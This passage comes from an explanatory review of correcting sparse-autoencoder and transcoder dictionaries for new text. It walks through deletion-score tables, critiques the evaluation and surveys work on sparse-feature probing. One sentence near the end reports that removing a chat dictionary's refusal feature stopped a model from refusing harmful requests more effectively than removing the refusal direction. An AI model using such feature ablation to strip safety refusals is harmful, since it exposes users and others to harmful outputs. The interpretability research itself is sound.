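Lim and colleagues correct a dictionary without changing the encoder, so the same features are active with the same strengths. First, they rotate the dictionary's *r* main directions into the new active subspace, using the rotation that changes the dictionary least, and discard everything outside those directions. Second, they refit the decoder to about 2,000 new activations by regression, with penalties for leaving the subspace and for moving far from the rotated dictionary. One run takes under three seconds for either model,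 not counting the search for good settings, while retraining takes 39 minutes to four hours.

Their main measure is a deletion test, with the problems that such tests have on image classifiers:

deletion score = (logit with all features − logit without the top 32) / |logit with all features − logit with none|

A higher score counts as better. The score can exceed 1, because the features that remain may lower the token's logit. If the logit is 10 with all the features, 4 with none and 1 without the top 32, the score is (10 − 1) / (10 − 4) = 1.5. It's hard to say why a score of 1.5 should be better than a score of 1.

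These are the scores for transcoders on the three kinds of new text:

| Method | GPT-2: later web text | GPT-2: filings | GPT-2: false-answer prompts | Pythia: later web text | Pythia: filings | Pythia: false-answer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |
| FaithfulSAE | 1.186 | 1.134 | 0.740 | 1.056 | 0.822 | 1.171 |
| Retraining on new text | 1.118 | 1.034 | 0.528 | 1.315 | 0.821 | 1.393 |
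| SAEBoost | 1.476 | 1.542 | 0.921 | 1.296 | 1.297 | 1.530 |
| Lim and colleagues' correction | 1.494 | 1.618 | 0.963 | 1.354 | 1.652 | 1.693 |

The correction has the highest score in every column, and SAEBoost usually comes second. For sparse autoencoders, the correction scores highest in five of six cases, and retraining scores slightly higher in the sixth (1.681 against 1.677). SAEBoost does less well with sparse autoencoders, scoring below the unchanged GPT-2 dictionary on web text and filings. Training on the model's own writing has no consistent effect.

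The correction also brings the GPT-2 transcoder's change in loss closer to zero, from 0.028 to 0.017 on web text, 0.020 to 0.001 on filings and 0.047 to 0.001 on the false-answer prompts. Some of these differences may be noise, since the change in loss on the false-answer prompts was 0.0014 when Lim and colleagues used 2,048 activations, 0.0121 with 4,096 and 0.0018 with 8,192.

The retrained GPT-2 transcoder changed the loss by 0.276 on those prompts, far more than the unchanged one did. A dictionary trained on the new text should reconstruct it better than an old one, so the training probably went wrong, and beating this baseline proves little.

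Lim and colleagues used 1,000 prompts per test, scored only the last token of each, and report no error ranges for these comparisons. They chose the correction's settings separately for each kind of text by watching the deletion score and the loss on held-out activations, which gives the correction an advantage over any method not tuned the same way. The gain was tiny on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the deletion score rose from 0.789 to 0.794 and the change in loss fell from 0.065 to 0.060.

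### Closing the gap completely

If the gap caused the poor scores, removing it should fix them. Lim and colleagues tested each step separately on the GPT-2 transcoder and the false-answer prompts, this time with *r* = 32.

| Version | Gap | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotation and refit | 1.59 | 0.96 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |

Rotation alone closed the gap completely and lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.44.

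Features can span the right subspace and still point in the wrong directions. Suppose two features point east and north and have strengths 3 and 1, so they rebuild the point (3, 1). Rotating both directions 90 degrees counterclockwise keeps them in the same plane, so the gap between the old and new subspaces is zero, but the same strengths now rebuild (−1, 3). The encoder's strengths are suited to the old directions, so the decoder needs refitting after a rotation.

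Lim and colleagues conclude that the steps complement each other, and the full correction beats the refit alone. But the refit alone achieved half of the gain in the deletion score and about 90% of the improvement in the loss, from 0.0473 to 0.0058, so much of the benefit seems to come from ordinary regression on the new activations. Rotation isn't always harmful, since the chosen settings in four of the six tests on sparse autoencoders used rotation alone, with 512 or more directions, and the score still improved.

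### Scores on the original text

The account assumes that explanations get worse on new text, which can only be tested by comparing their scores there with their scores on the original text. Lim and colleagues report the scores for the original text in an appendix, using held-out passages from the training collections.

| Unchanged dictionary | Original text | Later web text | Filings | False-answer prompts |
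|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| Pythia-1.4B transcoder | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |
| Pythia-1.4B sparse autoencoder | 1.438 | 1.536 | 1.690 | 1.425 |

Seven of the nine scores on new text are higher than on the original text, and one is lower by only 0.013. The only clear fall is for GPT-2 on the false-answer prompts, the prompts used to test the steps separately. The Pythia sparse autoencoder's change in loss was 0.0246 on the original text and between 0.0170 and 0.0252 on the new texts, so it shows no general decline either.

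The correction also raised the deletion score on the original text, for example from 1.011 to 1.109 for GPT-2. Lim and colleagues attribute this to small differences between the 2,000 passages they used and the full training collection. A simpler explanation is that refitting a decoder raises this score on any text. These results are therefore weak evidence that the correction repairs damage from distribution shift, though it may well be useful. Kissane and colleagues' swap of web text and chat is better evidence that such damage exists.

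Adapting a dictionary also affects what its feature names mean. The correction leaves each feature active on the same tokens, so a description of when it activates still holds, but it changes the feature's direction and therefore its effect on the output. For features related to nationalities, first names and professions, 4–7% of the direct effects on the logits changed sign.

### Known and unknown concepts

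Other researchers have studied whether sparse features are useful on new data, rather than whether they reproduce the model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried using them to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Sparse features did worse than linear probes trained directly on the activations, and the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

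In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question has an answer. Probes did better than these features within each domain, and the features transferred inconsistently to new domains. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried using sparse features to find misleading correlations and faulty datasets, but simple methods gave similar results. A related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

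Research on sparse autoencoders continues despite these results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls it reasonable to pursue better ones, as long as nobody takes this to mean that current ones are great. Kissane and colleagues found it encouraging that training on the right text worked, although they had hoped to train a dictionary once and use it for everything. Removing their chat dictionary's refusal feature from the model was slightly more effective at stopping it from refusing harmful requests than removing the refusal direction. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses sparse features to build detectors that people can inspect.

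Another reply is that comparing sparse autoencoders with probes tests them on the wrong use. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) that makes this point in its title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels and could suggest concepts that a labelled dataset such as ADE20k lacks. For this purpose, it doesn't have to reproduce the model's output closely, but it does have to contain the concept. Someone searching the web-text dictionary for what makes Qwen refuse a request would have found that one of the three features that contributed most responds to line breaks in text about chemistry.
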